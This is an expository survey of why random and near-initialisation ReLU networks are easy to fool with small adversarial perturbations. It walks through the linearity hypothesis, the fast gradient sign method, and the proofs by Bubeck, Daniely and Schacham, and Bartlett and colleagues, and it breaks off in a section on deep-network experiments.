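# Near-linear behaviour of deep networks close to initialisation, and what it implies for adversarial examples

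## What does it mean for a network to be nearly linear in its input, and why would that make it easy to fool?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, in a carefully chosen direction, so that a machine-learning model's output changes sharply. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it, even though both versions look the same to a person. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks at the end of 2013. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that this happens because networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input, and a linear function of many variables is easy to push from one answer to another.

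Trained networks are hard to analyse mathematically, so theorists have mostly studied this idea in networks whose weights are still random, or have moved only slightly from random values, where they can prove how the output behaves.

### Networks, random weights and adversarial perturbations

A fully connected network turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into an output by way of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers that the previous layer produced and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to that sum. The commonest choice in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, t), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Their number ℓ gives the network's depth, and the number of units in a hidden layer, k, is its width. If σ stands for the ReLU and W₁, W₂ and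 W₃ are tables of weights, a network with two hidden layers computes

f(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁ x)).

A "two-layer network" has one hidden layer, since by convention the output layer counts as the second. The network here outputs a single number, and the sign of that number is its answer to a yes-or-no question.

Training starts from random weights, a state called initialisation. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) studies networks whose weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one over the number of inputs to their layer. This variance keeps the signals at a steady size. If an input x with d coordinates has norm (Euclidean length) √d, a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. A unit in the first layer then adds up d terms, each with variance about 1/d, so the sum is also about 1 in size, however large d is.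 For ReLU networks this scale is only a convenience, because doubling all the weights of one layer doubles every output without changing its sign.

The input gradient, ∇f(x), is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the d input coordinates. It points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise per unit of distance.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, define an adversarial perturbation as a vector δ, far shorter than the input x, for which f(x + δ) and f(x) have opposite signs. The adversarial example is the altered input x + δ. The definition does not refer to correct labels. A random network has learned no task, so neither sign is correct and a change of sign is not a mistake. This leaves a gap between the theory and the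 practical worry. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that the phenomenon is interesting because people perform the same tasks without suffering from it. Results on random networks concern only how sensitive an architecture is before training.

### A linear function of 10,000 variables

The simplest case is f(x) = w·x, with input dimension d = 10,000. Let x have norm √d = 100, and let w be a random vector of length 1. A typical coordinate of x is then about 1 in size, and a typical coordinate of w is about 0.01. The output is a sum of 10,000 products, each about 0.01 in size. Their signs are random, so they mostly cancel, and the size of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms. The output is therefore about 100 × 0.01 = 1 in size.

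Moving x a distance t in the direction opposite to w lowers the output by exactly t, because the gradient of f is w at every point. If f(x) was 1, a step slightly longer than 1 makes the output negative. That step is about 1% of the input's norm, and it changes a typical coordinate from something like 1.00 to 0.99. Such a small step is enough because it contributes 10,000 products of the form wᵢ × wᵢ, each only about 0.0001, which all have the same sign and so add up to 1 instead of cancelling.

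A step of length 1 in a random direction shifts the output by only about 0.01, because of the same cancellation that kept f(x) small. Random noise would have to be about as long as x itself before it regularly flipped the sign. A linear function can therefore be very easy to flip on purpose even when it is very stable under noise.

For any linear function without a constant term, the shortest step that brings the output to zero has length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. As a fraction of the input's norm this is

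|f(x)| / (‖∇f(x)‖ ‖x‖),

which equals the cosine, sign aside, of the angle between the input and the gradient. Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the ratio is of order 1/√d. That comes to about 3.6% for the 28 × 28 pixel digits of MNIST, 1.8% for the 32 × 32 colour images of CIFAR-10, and 0.26% for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. In three dimensions it would be more than a half, and nobody would call the perturbation small.

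This result requires many dimensions and a gradient nearly at right angles to the input, as well as linearity. Random weights provide such a gradient. If w pointed along x instead, the output would be 100, and cancelling it would take a step as long as x.

### The linearity hypothesis of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too linearly. The usual explanations at the time were extreme nonlinearity and overfitting to the training data. Engineers choose components such as the ReLU because nearly linear behaviour makes a network easy to train, and they tune networks with S-shaped activations to stay mostly in the range where the curve is close to straight. On this view, the near-linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to fool.

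Their version of the linear calculation measured a perturbation by the largest change to any single coordinate (the max norm) rather than by Euclidean length. With a limit of ε per coordinate, the change to x that increases w·x the most is ε times the sign of each weight. If there are n weights with average size m, the output moves by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε is fixed. In the example with 10,000 variables, the average size of a weight is about 0.008, so ε = 0.0125 is enough to move the output by 1. The Euclidean length of that change is 1.25, not much more than the shortest step that would move the output as far.

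For a real network they replaced w with the gradient of J, the cost that training minimises, taken with respect to the input. The resulting recipe is the fast gradient sign method:

perturbation = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient and no search, whereas Szegedy and colleagues used an optimisation procedure that required much more computation. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier, which is close to a purely linear model, to 99.9%. A maxout network (a network whose units output the largest of several weighted sums) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15%.

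A quarter of the pixel range is a big change, and its Euclidean length on MNIST is 7, well outside the 1/√d scale of the linear example. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST images are essentially black and white and that people can easily read the altered digits. Their ImageNet illustration is more striking because an ε of only 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, changed the label GoogLeNet gave.

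Near-linearity predicts that a single step will succeed, but that success is only indirect evidence, since a step can also cross a decision boundary on a function that bends along the way. A plot in the same paper gives more direct evidence. It shows the ten class scores of a maxout network for one digit as ε varies. The scores are conspicuously piecewise linear, and the wrong answers are stable over wide ranges of ε. The hypothesis would also explain why an example built against one model often fools another, because both models would resemble the same linear classifier. On adversarial examples that a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified, the two agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which is far less linear.

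A rival explanation comes from geometry. In many high-dimensional distributions, such as points spread evenly over a sphere, almost every point lies close to any boundary that cuts the distribution into two sizeable parts. Montanari and Wu (2022) observe in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that this explains why adversarial examples are abundant, but not why one gradient step finds them so easily. Approximate linearity would explain both, but trained networks may not be approximately linear. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) found in *How Local Is Local Enough?* that trained image encoders typically depart from their linear prediction at changes of less than one gray level.

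### How close to linear is close enough?

For a nonlinear function, the gradient at x gives only a forecast of what a step will do. The actual change in the output is the accumulated slope along the path, so the forecast can be wrong only to the extent that the gradient changes on the way. Bartlett and colleagues put this as an inequality for a step u:

|f(x + u) − f(x) − u·∇f(x)| ≤ ‖u‖ × (the largest value of ‖∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)‖ for ‖v‖ ≤ ‖u‖).

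The step has to cover a distance of about |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ to reach zero. It is therefore enough that, within roughly that distance of x, the gradient changes by much less than its own length:

‖∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)‖ ≪ ‖∇f(x)‖ whenever ‖v‖ ≲ |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖.

A network is locally linear near an input x if its gradient changes little, relative to its length, over the distance of the step. Suppose f(x) = 1, the gradient at x has length 1, and it changes by at most 20% of that length within a distance of 1.5. If the gradient were constant, a step of 1.5 against it would bring the output to −0.5. The change in the gradient adds an error of at most 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so the true output lies between −0.8 and −0.2, and the sign has flipped. If the gradient could change by its whole length over the same distance, the output might end anywhere between −2 and 1, so the sign would not be guaranteed to flip.

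The condition is weaker than the phrase "nearly linear" may suggest. When the input has norm 100 and the step has length 1, the gradient has to stay roughly constant only over a distance of about 1% of the input's norm, and the function can behave in any way further out. Bubeck and colleagues proved that random two-layer networks satisfy the condition over a broad range of widths. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because whether the step succeeds depends only on how the function behaves along the step's path. Montanari and Wu need approximate linearity only along the gradient direction.

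Local linearity makes a network easy to fool only if the ratio |f(x)|/(‖∇f(x)‖ ‖x‖) is also small. The function 5 + 0.01 w·x, with w and x as before, has a constant gradient, but flipping its sign would take a step of about 500, five times the norm of the input. The ReLU networks in these proofs have no such constant terms, so f(x) equals ∇f(x)·x exactly, at any depth. The ratio is therefore the cosine of the angle between input and gradient, as it was for the linear function.

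### Exact linearity inside a region, approximate linearity across many

A ReLU network is exactly linear within small patches of its input space. An input's activation pattern records which units are on and which are off. As long as the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either always copies its input or always outputs zero, so the network is a single linear function, given by a product of weight matrices with some rows set to zero. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) describes how to find the patch around a given input. Each unit contributes one linear inequality, and the patch is the set of inputs that satisfy all of them. The paper's network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, which gives 3,072 inequalities, not counting the limits on pixel values.

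These linear patches are far too small to explain adversarial examples. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that at initialisation the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of units. In their experiments on networks for MNIST, this distance multiplied by the number of units stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5, before and during training. For a random two-layer network with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, in the scaling used above, the nearest boundary is about 0.0001 away, while the step that flips the output's sign has a length of about 1, roughly 10,000 times as far.

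A rough count shows why the input can cross so many boundaries with little change in the gradient. A sideways step of length 1 from a point at distance 100 from the origin changes the input's direction by about 0.01 radians. The probability that a random unit switches on or off is that angle divided by π, so about 32 of the 10,000 units switch. Each unit that is on adds a vector of length about 0.01 to the gradient. Thirty-two such vectors in unrelated directions add up to a length of about 0.06, while the whole gradient has a length of about 0.7, so the gradient changes by only about 8%.

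This count applies to a step in a random direction. An adversarial step follows the gradient, which depends on the same weights that determine which units switch. The local-linearity condition must hold in every direction, including the worst, so a proof has to account for this dependence.

A network is approximately linear when the linear functions of nearby regions are similar, and the size of any one region is a poor guide to this. Zhang and Wu tested the similarity in networks trained on MNIST. They moved away from test images in directions that leave the class scores unchanged to first order, and compared the gradient that separates the two leading classes in each new region with the one at the start. The directions of these gradients agreed closely. Zhang and Wu also warn, citing earlier work on "shattered gradients", that the agreement falls off rapidly as networks get deeper, until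 the gradients resemble white noise.

### Linear in the input and linear in the parameters

Much of the work on wide networks uses "linear" in a different sense, to describe how the output responds when the weights change and the input is fixed. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, during training, the outputs of sufficiently wide networks are linear in the updates to their parameters, "but not usually their inputs". A deep network without activation functions is linear in its input but not in its weights. With two layers of one unit each, it computes f(x) = a·b·x, so doubling x doubles the output, but doubling both weights quadruples it.

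Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, write out the linearised two-layer network in full. Let the network have hidden weights wᵢ and output weights aᵢ, with a factor of 1/√k in front of the sum over units. If training changes aᵢ by a small amount bᵢ and wᵢ by a small vector cᵢ, the new output is approximately

f(x) + (1/√k) Σ bᵢ σ(wᵢ·x) + (1/√k) Σ aᵢ (cᵢ·x) σ′(wᵢ·x),

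where σ′, the slope of the activation function, is 1 for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off. Doubling every bᵢ and cᵢ doubles the added terms, so the expression is linear in the changes to the weights. The input x still sits inside σ and σ′, and as a function of x the expression can bend as much as the original network did.

This approximation is good when the weights barely move. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the term "lazy training" for cases where the network follows nearly the same path as its linearised version throughout training. The weights can stay near their starting values while the network fits its data because a very large number of tiny changes add up, much as they do in an adversarial perturbation. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which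 describes this kind of training. For two inputs x and x′, the NTK is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights, and it measures how much a training step that moves the output at x′ also moves the output at x. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant during training, so training becomes a problem mathematicians know how to solve.

A network can be nearly linear in its weights, as in the lazy regime, without being nearly linear in its input, and vice versa. The lazy regime matters for adversarial examples because it keeps the weights near their random starting values, where the proofs about random networks may still hold. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) uses this to extend the analysis of single-step attacks from random networks to trained ones. It is less certain how widely the result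 applies in practice, since Chizat and colleagues found that the convolutional networks commonly used in computer vision perform worse when trained in this regime.

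## What has been proved for two-layer networks with random weights?

Bubeck and colleagues proved that random networks with one hidden layer are locally close to linear. The gradient of such a network barely changes over the distance an attacker needs to move the input, so a single step along it flips the sign of the output. Daniely and Schacham had already shown that many small gradient steps flip the sign when the hidden layer is much narrower than the input, and had conjectured that the restriction on width was unnecessary.

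### The model and the two theorems

The network has k hidden units and computes

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x),

where ψ is the activation function. Each weight vector wᵢ has d independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1/d, so its length is close to 1. Each output weight aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has norm √d and does not depend on the weights. Every wᵢ·x is then a standard Gaussian number, and by the central limit theorem the output of a wide network is roughly Gaussian too, with mean zero. Its variance is the average of ψ(X)² over a standard Gaussian X. For the ReLU this is ½, so a typical output is about 0.7 in size.

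The first theorem covers smooth activation functions: ψ must not be constant, its slope must be bounded, and the slope must change at a bounded rate. Let γ be the probability of failure that one is willing to accept. There are constants C₁ to C₄, which depend only on ψ, such that under the conditions

k ≥ C₁ log³(1/γ) and d ≥ C₂ log(k/γ) log(1/γ),

the outputs at x and at x + η∇f(x) have opposite signs with probability at least 1 − γ. The multiplier η has the opposite sign to f(x), and its size is C₃√log(1/γ)/‖∇f(x)‖². The whole step is no longer than C₄√log(1/γ). This limit does not grow with d, whereas the norm of the input is √d, so the perturbation shrinks relative to the input as 1/√d. The second condition caps the width, because log k has to stay small compared with d. A width that meets this condition is called subexponential.

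The second theorem reaches the same conclusion for the ReLU, with other constants, under three conditions:

C₁ log⁶(d) log(1/γ) ≤ k,

C₂ log³(d) log(1/γ) ≤ d,

C₃ log⁴(k) log(1/γ) ≤ d/log(d).

The width k can therefore lie anywhere between a power of log d and roughly exp(d^0.24). A slightly modified proof would raise the exponent 0.24 to any number below ½. In the April 2021 preprint, Bubeck and colleagues needed k to be at least of order d log²(d), which left widths close to d uncovered. The published version covers them with a separate argument for narrower networks.

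The results extend to Gaussian output weights and to networks with bias terms. For the ReLU they hold for any nonzero x, while for smooth activations the norm of x must be of order √d.

### From value, slope and curvature to a flipped sign

The argument is easiest to follow for smooth activations. It combines three facts about the network near x: the output is not large, the gradient is not small, and the gradient changes slowly.

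The random signs aᵢ keep the output small. When f(x)² is expanded, the product of any two different terms averages to zero because aᵢaⱼ is equally likely to be −1 or +1, so the average of f(x)² equals the average of ψ(X)². Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent random terms is likely to stray from its mean, then shows that |f(x)| for a wide ReLU network is below about √(2 log(2/γ)) with probability at least 1 − γ. For γ = 0.01, this bound is about 3.3.

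The gradient is

∇f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ′(wᵢ·x) wᵢ.

The gradient's length is harder to estimate, because the factor ψ′(wᵢ·x) depends on the same vector wᵢ that it multiplies. Bubeck and colleagues split each wᵢ into a part along x and a part at right angles to x. For a Gaussian vector these two parts are independent, and ψ′(wᵢ·x) depends only on the part along x. The part of the gradient at right angles to x is therefore a sum of independent Gaussian vectors with known coefficients, and its squared length is close to the average of ψ′(wᵢ·x)². Dropping the part along x can only shorten the gradient, so this gives a lower bound on the gradient's length. In a ReLU network about half the units are on, so the average is about ½ and the gradient's length is about 0.7.

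These two facts determine how long the step would have to be if the network were exactly linear. In a wide ReLU network, the output has a standard deviation of 0.7 and the gradient has a length of 0.7, so the required distance |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ behaves like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. It averages 0.8 and is below 2 in about 95% of networks. For d = 10,000, where the input has norm 100, the average distance is 0.8% of the input's norm.

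The rate at which the gradient changes depends on the second derivative of f, which is the d × d matrix

∇²f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ″(wᵢ·x) wᵢwᵢᵀ.

Along a fixed unit vector u, the curvature is (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ″(wᵢ·x)(wᵢ·u)². Each (wᵢ·u)² is about 1/d and the signs are random, so the curvature is also about 1/d in size. The number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with d, and the largest of exponentially many Gaussian numbers is about √d times the size of a typical one. The greatest curvature in any direction is therefore about √d × 1/d = 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors.

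Over a distance r, the gradient changes by at most about r/√d. Its length is of order 1, so the change is negligible as long as r is far below √d. Bubeck and colleagues distinguish two scales. The function may be very complicated at the macroscopic scale, where a perturbation is comparable in length to the input, but it is essentially linear at the mesoscopic scale, where the perturbation is much shorter than √d. With d = 10,000, the macroscopic scale begins at lengths of around 100, while the attack needs a perturbation of length only about 1.

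A short lemma connects slow change in the gradient to the success of a single step. It is the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues for the case where the step follows the gradient. Let η now stand for the change in the output that the step would cause if the gradient were constant. For any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere,

|f(x + (η/‖∇f(x)‖²) ∇f(x)) − (f(x) + η)| ≤ |η| × (the largest value of ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + δ)‖/‖∇f(x)‖ for ‖δ‖ ≤ |η|/‖∇f(x)‖).

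If the gradient changes by less than half its length, a step in the right direction with |η| greater than 2|f(x)| will flip the sign of the output. Bubeck and colleagues use a longer step, which takes the output from f(x) to −f(x) or beyond.

### Why one fixed direction is not enough

The estimate of the gradient's change has to hold for the attacker's own step, which depends on the weights. Suppose instead that a displacement δ of length 1, at right angles to x, is chosen without looking at the weights. In the ReLU network with d = k = 10,000, the angle between x and x + δ is then about 0.01 radians. Dividing this angle by π gives the expected fraction of units that switch, which is about 0.3%, or 32 units.

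Bubeck and colleagues use a cruder bound, which is easier to carry through the rest of the proof. A unit can switch only if |wᵢ·δ| is at least as large as |wᵢ·x|. For any threshold t, this requires either |wᵢ·δ| ≥ t or |wᵢ·x| ≤ t. The shift wᵢ·δ has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so with t = √(2 log(d)/d) ≈ 0.043 the first event almost never happens, and the second has a probability of less than t. The resulting bound is

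√(2 log(d)/d) + 1/d ≈ 4.3%,

or 430 units. Even if 430 units did switch, the gradient would typically change by only about √0.043 ≈ 0.2, compared with its length of 0.7. For a fixed displacement the cruder bound is therefore good enough.

An attacker, however, chooses δ after seeing the weights. The gradient is a sum that includes aᵢwᵢ for every unit that is on, so a step against the gradient pushes the active units with aᵢ = +1 towards zero. In the example, a step of length 1 pushes these units by about 0.014, on top of the random shift of about 0.01. By a rough calculation, about 45 units then switch instead of 32. The effect is mild here, but an argument about a fixed δ cannot show that, or rule out another direction in which far more units switch.

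The proof gets round the dependence by bounding the gradient's change for every displacement up to some length R at once. It then no longer matters how the attacker chooses. The length of a vector equals its largest component along any unit vector v, so it is enough to bound

Φ(v, δ) = v·(∇f(x) − ∇f(x + δ))

for all pairs of a unit vector v and a displacement δ. For one fixed pair and a smooth activation, Bernstein's inequality shows that Φ is of order R/d, and that much larger values are exponentially unlikely.

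To extend the result from one pair to all pairs, Bubeck and colleagues lay a grid over the set of pairs, fine enough that every pair lies within a small distance ε of a grid point. They then apply the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of many events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the chance of failure at each grid point is below γ divided by the number of points, then with probability at least 1 − γ no grid point fails. Finally, they show that Φ cannot change much between a grid point and the pairs within ε of it.

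The grid has up to (10R/ε)^(2d) points, which is 10^100,000 when ε = 1/k, R = 1 and d = k = 10,000. The method still works because the bound on Φ grows only with the square root of the logarithm of this number. With ε = 1/k, the logarithm is about 2d log(10Rk), so for a wide network the bound rises from order R/d for one pair to order R√(log(Rk)/d) for all pairs, which still tends to zero as d grows.

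The upper limit on width comes from the same calculation. The grid spacing has to be as small as 1/k because, by the proof's estimate, Φ could vary between grid points at a rate that grows like √k. The final bound therefore contains log k, and if k grows exponentially with d, the ratio log(k)/d no longer shrinks. Bubeck and colleagues call their estimate naive and suggest that a better one might remove the limit for smooth activations.

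### Why the ReLU needs a third scale

With a smooth activation, two inputs that are very close have nearly the same gradient, so the proof can cover the space between grid points. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its weighted sum crosses zero. Two inputs can therefore be arbitrarily close and still have different gradients, and the second derivative is of no use. So the ReLU proof has to treat displacements much shorter than 1 (the microscopic scale) separately.

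For networks whose width k is well above d, Bubeck and colleagues solve the problem by counting the units that switch. The probability that a given unit switches within ε of a given grid point is about 2ε. They use a very fine grid, with ε = R^(−4/3) k^(−4), and show that at most 4d units can switch within ε of any grid point. They also show that any group of 4d units contributes at most about √(d/k) to the gradient, up to logarithmic factors. This is negligible only if k is well above d, which explains the preprint's condition on width.

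The proof for narrower networks uses a different argument, which refines one by Daniely and Schacham. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the vectors wᵢ. With high probability, W stretches every displacement by at most a factor of order 1 + √(k/d), so a short displacement shifts the units' weighted sums by only a limited total amount. A unit switches only if its weighted sum shifts by more than that sum's initial distance from zero, and few of the sums start close to zero.

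With d = k = 10,000, the stretching factor is about 2, so for a displacement of length 1 the squares of all the shifts add up to at most about 4. An attacker who could distribute this total freely would switch the most units by shifting those nearest to zero, and could switch about 900 of the 10,000. No displacement of length 1 can therefore switch more than about 900 units. In the general proof, the corresponding limit is 300k/log³(d) units, and a union bound over all groups of that size shows that none of them changes the gradient much.

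### Theorems for very large dimensions

The proofs establish what happens as d grows, but they give weak numerical guarantees at realistic sizes. If all the unspecified constants in the ReLU theorem, and log(1/γ), were 1, then at d = 10,000 the first condition would require a width of at least 610,000 and the third a width of at most about 310, so no network could satisfy both. The argument for narrower networks bounds the gradient's change by 60/log(d), which is below 1 only when d exceeds 10^26.

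Experiments show the behaviour at far smaller sizes. For each combination of d and k, Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random ReLU networks and tested 100 random inputs on each, looking for the smallest multiple η of the gradient, up to 20, that flipped the output's sign. For networks with one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, they found a flip every time.

At the lower end of that range, the success rate is weak evidence because the step can be longer than the input. An input with 50 coordinates has a norm of about 7, while 20 times a gradient of length 0.7 is a step of length 14. The average smallest successful η and the length of the gradient are more informative. Both stayed roughly constant as d and k increased, so the length of the step stayed about the same while the norm of the input grew as √d, as the theorem predicts.

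### A direction that works for almost every input

Bubeck and colleagues remark that, for the ReLU, their proof would also work with a step along Σ aᵢwᵢ instead of the gradient. This direction does not depend on x. They do not write out the proof, but a short calculation shows why the claim is plausible.

The ReLU is half a linear function and half an absolute value, since max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2. If v = (1/√k) Σ aᵢwᵢ, the network is therefore

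f(x) = ½ v·x + (1/(2√k)) Σ aᵢ |wᵢ·x|.

The first term is exactly linear, and v has length about 1, so this term contributes the same gradient, of length about ½, at every input. The second term's gradient also has length about ½, but it changes from input to input and is nearly at right angles to v at a typical input. The full gradient therefore has length √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.7. The output rises at a rate of about ½ along v, compared with 0.7 along the gradient. An attacker who uses v has to take a step about 1.4 times as long, but the only thing they need to know about the input is the sign of the network's output there.

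The remark depends on the slope of the ReLU, which averages ½ over a standard Gaussian input. The slope of a cosine averages zero, so networks with cosine activations would have no such common direction, although the theorem for smooth activations covers such networks.

*Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result that holds for any weights, random or not. The steepest slope of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is at least half that of the linear network you get by deleting the ReLUs. The paper also shows that this bound can fail with two hidden layers, because the network can be constant even when its linear counterpart is not.

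A perturbation that works on many inputs is called universal. Researchers have found universal perturbations for trained image classifiers, and some of these also work on networks other than the one they were made for. The random model accounts for perturbations that work across inputs, but not for those that work across networks. The vector v depends on the weights, and the vectors v of two independently drawn networks are almost perpendicular. With d = 10,000, a step of length 1 along the first network's v changes that network's output by about 0.5 and the second network's output by about 0.005.

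In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved that training two-layer ReLU networks on data that form well-separated clusters leads to networks that a small perturbation can fool. This perturbation depends only on the distribution of the data, not on the test example or the particular network, so different trained networks can share it.

### One input, most inputs, every input

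Both of Bubeck and colleagues' theorems concern a single input fixed before the weights are drawn. Daniely and Schacham noted, for their own theorem, that such a guarantee extends to most inputs from any distribution. If the attack fails on each input with probability at most γ, then on average over networks it fails on at most a fraction γ of inputs. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, so at most a fraction √γ of networks can resist the attack on more than a fraction √γ of inputs. With γ = 0.01, at least 90% of networks are vulnerable on at least 90% of inputs.

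No such result can hold for every input. For an input of norm √d that points along v, the linear term alone gives an output of about √d/2, or 50 when d = 10,000. Geuchen and colleagues proved a bound on the gradient of a random two-layer ReLU network that holds for all inputs at once. In the scaling used here, the bound is a constant independent of d and k. (Their output weights are Gaussian rather than ±1.) Reducing an output of 50 to zero therefore takes a perturbation comparable in length to the input. Such inputs are rare, and one has to know the weights to find them.

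The bound on the gradient also shows that a single gradient step on a random two-layer network does about as well as any attack could, up to a constant factor. At a typical input the output is of order 1, and the slope is nowhere larger than a constant, so no attack can flip the sign with a step much shorter than order 1. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that, similarly, a perturbation of order ‖x‖/√d is essentially the shortest that can flip the sign of a random linear function.

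### What the theorems left open

The published version covered widths near d, which left only exponential widths open for two-layer networks. As the width k tends to infinity, the random network becomes a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For polynomial activations, physicists and mathematicians had already studied this limit as a model of disordered magnets, and Bubeck and colleagues took those results as a sign that adversarial examples would persist. Montanari and Wu later proved that they do, with no upper limit on the width.

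The other open question was whether gradient descent also finds adversarial examples in random networks with many layers. Daniely and Schacham had conjectured that it does, and Bubeck and colleagues' experiments with up to six hidden layers agreed with this, but Bubeck and colleagues' proof relies on there being only one hidden layer. With one hidden layer, whether a unit switches depends on the input and a single Gaussian weight vector. In a deeper network, a unit that switches in one layer also changes the inputs to every layer after it.

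## How was the result extended to networks with many layers?

The first theorem about deep networks came before the two-layer theorem. In 2020, Daniely and Schacham proved that gradient flow finds adversarial examples in random ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided that each layer is much narrower than the one before it. In June 2021, Bartlett and colleagues replaced this condition with a far looser one. They also strengthened the result by proving that the networks are locally linear and that a single gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example.

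### Networks that narrow at every layer

Daniely and Schacham study networks in which the ratio of each layer's width to the previous layer's tends to zero as d grows. For any fixed nonzero input x, with probability tending to 1, a gradient flow from x flips the sign of the output within a path length of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the input moves continuously along the gradient at its current position. The theorem requires the width of the last hidden layer only to tend to infinity, but the proof as written needs it to be much larger than log d.

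The work grew out of a 2019 result by Adi Shamir and colleagues, who showed that changing a few input coordinates can flip a ReLU network's output, but put no limit on the size of those changes. Daniely and Schacham show how large the changes can be, using a linear function with weights of size at most 1/√d and an output of at least 1. With d = 10,000 coordinates, each weight is at most 0.01, so an attacker who changes only one coordinate must move it by at least 100 to flip the output's sign. If legitimate coordinates lie between −1 and 1, such an input is easy to detect. Limiting the Euclidean length of the change rules out such large moves.

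The proof has to keep the gradient from vanishing along the path of the flow. For a network with two hidden layers, the gradient at a point y, written as a row, is the product

W₃ D₂(y) W₂ D₁(y) W₁,

where D₁(y) and D₂(y) are diagonal matrices that hold a 1 for each unit that is on at y and a 0 for each unit that is off. If this product has a length of at least c at every point near x, the flow lowers |f| at a rate of at least c and reaches zero within a distance of |f(x)|/c.

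Daniely and Schacham obtain the lower bound from a property they call surjectivity. A matrix W is c-surjective if the vectors Wu, for all u of length at most 1, cover the ball of radius c. The product of ℓ + 1 such matrices is c^(ℓ+1)-surjective. A matrix with a single row is c-surjective exactly when that row has length at least c. The gradient is a single row, so its length is at least c^(ℓ+1).

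Each unit that is off removes a column from the next weight matrix. The proof therefore requires each matrix to stay surjective after many of its columns are removed, whichever ones they are. A Gaussian matrix with far more columns than rows has this property with overwhelming probability.

In a network with 10,000 inputs and hidden layers of 1,000 and 100 units, W₁ is about 0.68-surjective by standard estimates for Gaussian matrices. About 500 of the 1,000 columns of W₂ remain at x, and the reduced matrix is about 0.39-surjective. About 50 of the output row's 100 entries remain, which gives it a length of about 0.71. The gradient at x therefore has a length of at least 0.68 × 0.39 × 0.71 ≈ 0.19. This bound is positive but crude, since the gradient's typical length is 0.5.

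The bound also has to hold at the points around x. Each layer stretches distances by at most a constant factor, so moving the input by a distance of order √(log d) changes the vector of signals in any layer by a distance of the same order. The square of that distance is of order log d. A unit whose input at x is at least c turns off only if its input drops by at least c, which contributes at least c² to the squared distance. Only about log d such units can therefore turn off, and every layer has many more active units than that.

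This argument fails for layers of equal width. If W₂ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and half of the columns drop out, the remaining 500 columns span at most 500 dimensions, so they cannot fill a ball in 1,000-dimensional space. The gradient may still be long, but surjectivity gives no lower bound on its length.

The argument also does not constrain the gradient's direction, which could turn by 90 degrees while the gradient's length stays the same. Gradient flow would follow the turn and keep descending, but a single long step would continue in the original direction, in which the output no longer changes. The theorem therefore does not show that the network is locally linear or that one step is enough.

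A conference reviewer of Daniely and Schacham's paper noted another limitation, that the "constant" in the length of the flow grows exponentially with depth. In the example, if the output is as large as the proof allows, √(log d) ≈ 3, a gradient of at least 0.19 along the whole path would guarantee a flip only within a distance of about 16. The gradient at x predicts a distance of 0.8 on average.

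Daniely and Schacham conjectured that their theorem holds without the condition on widths, and that a similar result holds for convolutional networks. Their experiment on trained networks used hidden layers of equal width.

### One to six hidden layers in an experiment

Bubeck and colleagues tested the conjecture for general widths on random ReLU networks with one to six hidden layers of equal width k. As with one hidden layer, they tried multiples η of the gradient, with |η| below 20, on 10,000 samples for each combination of d and k.

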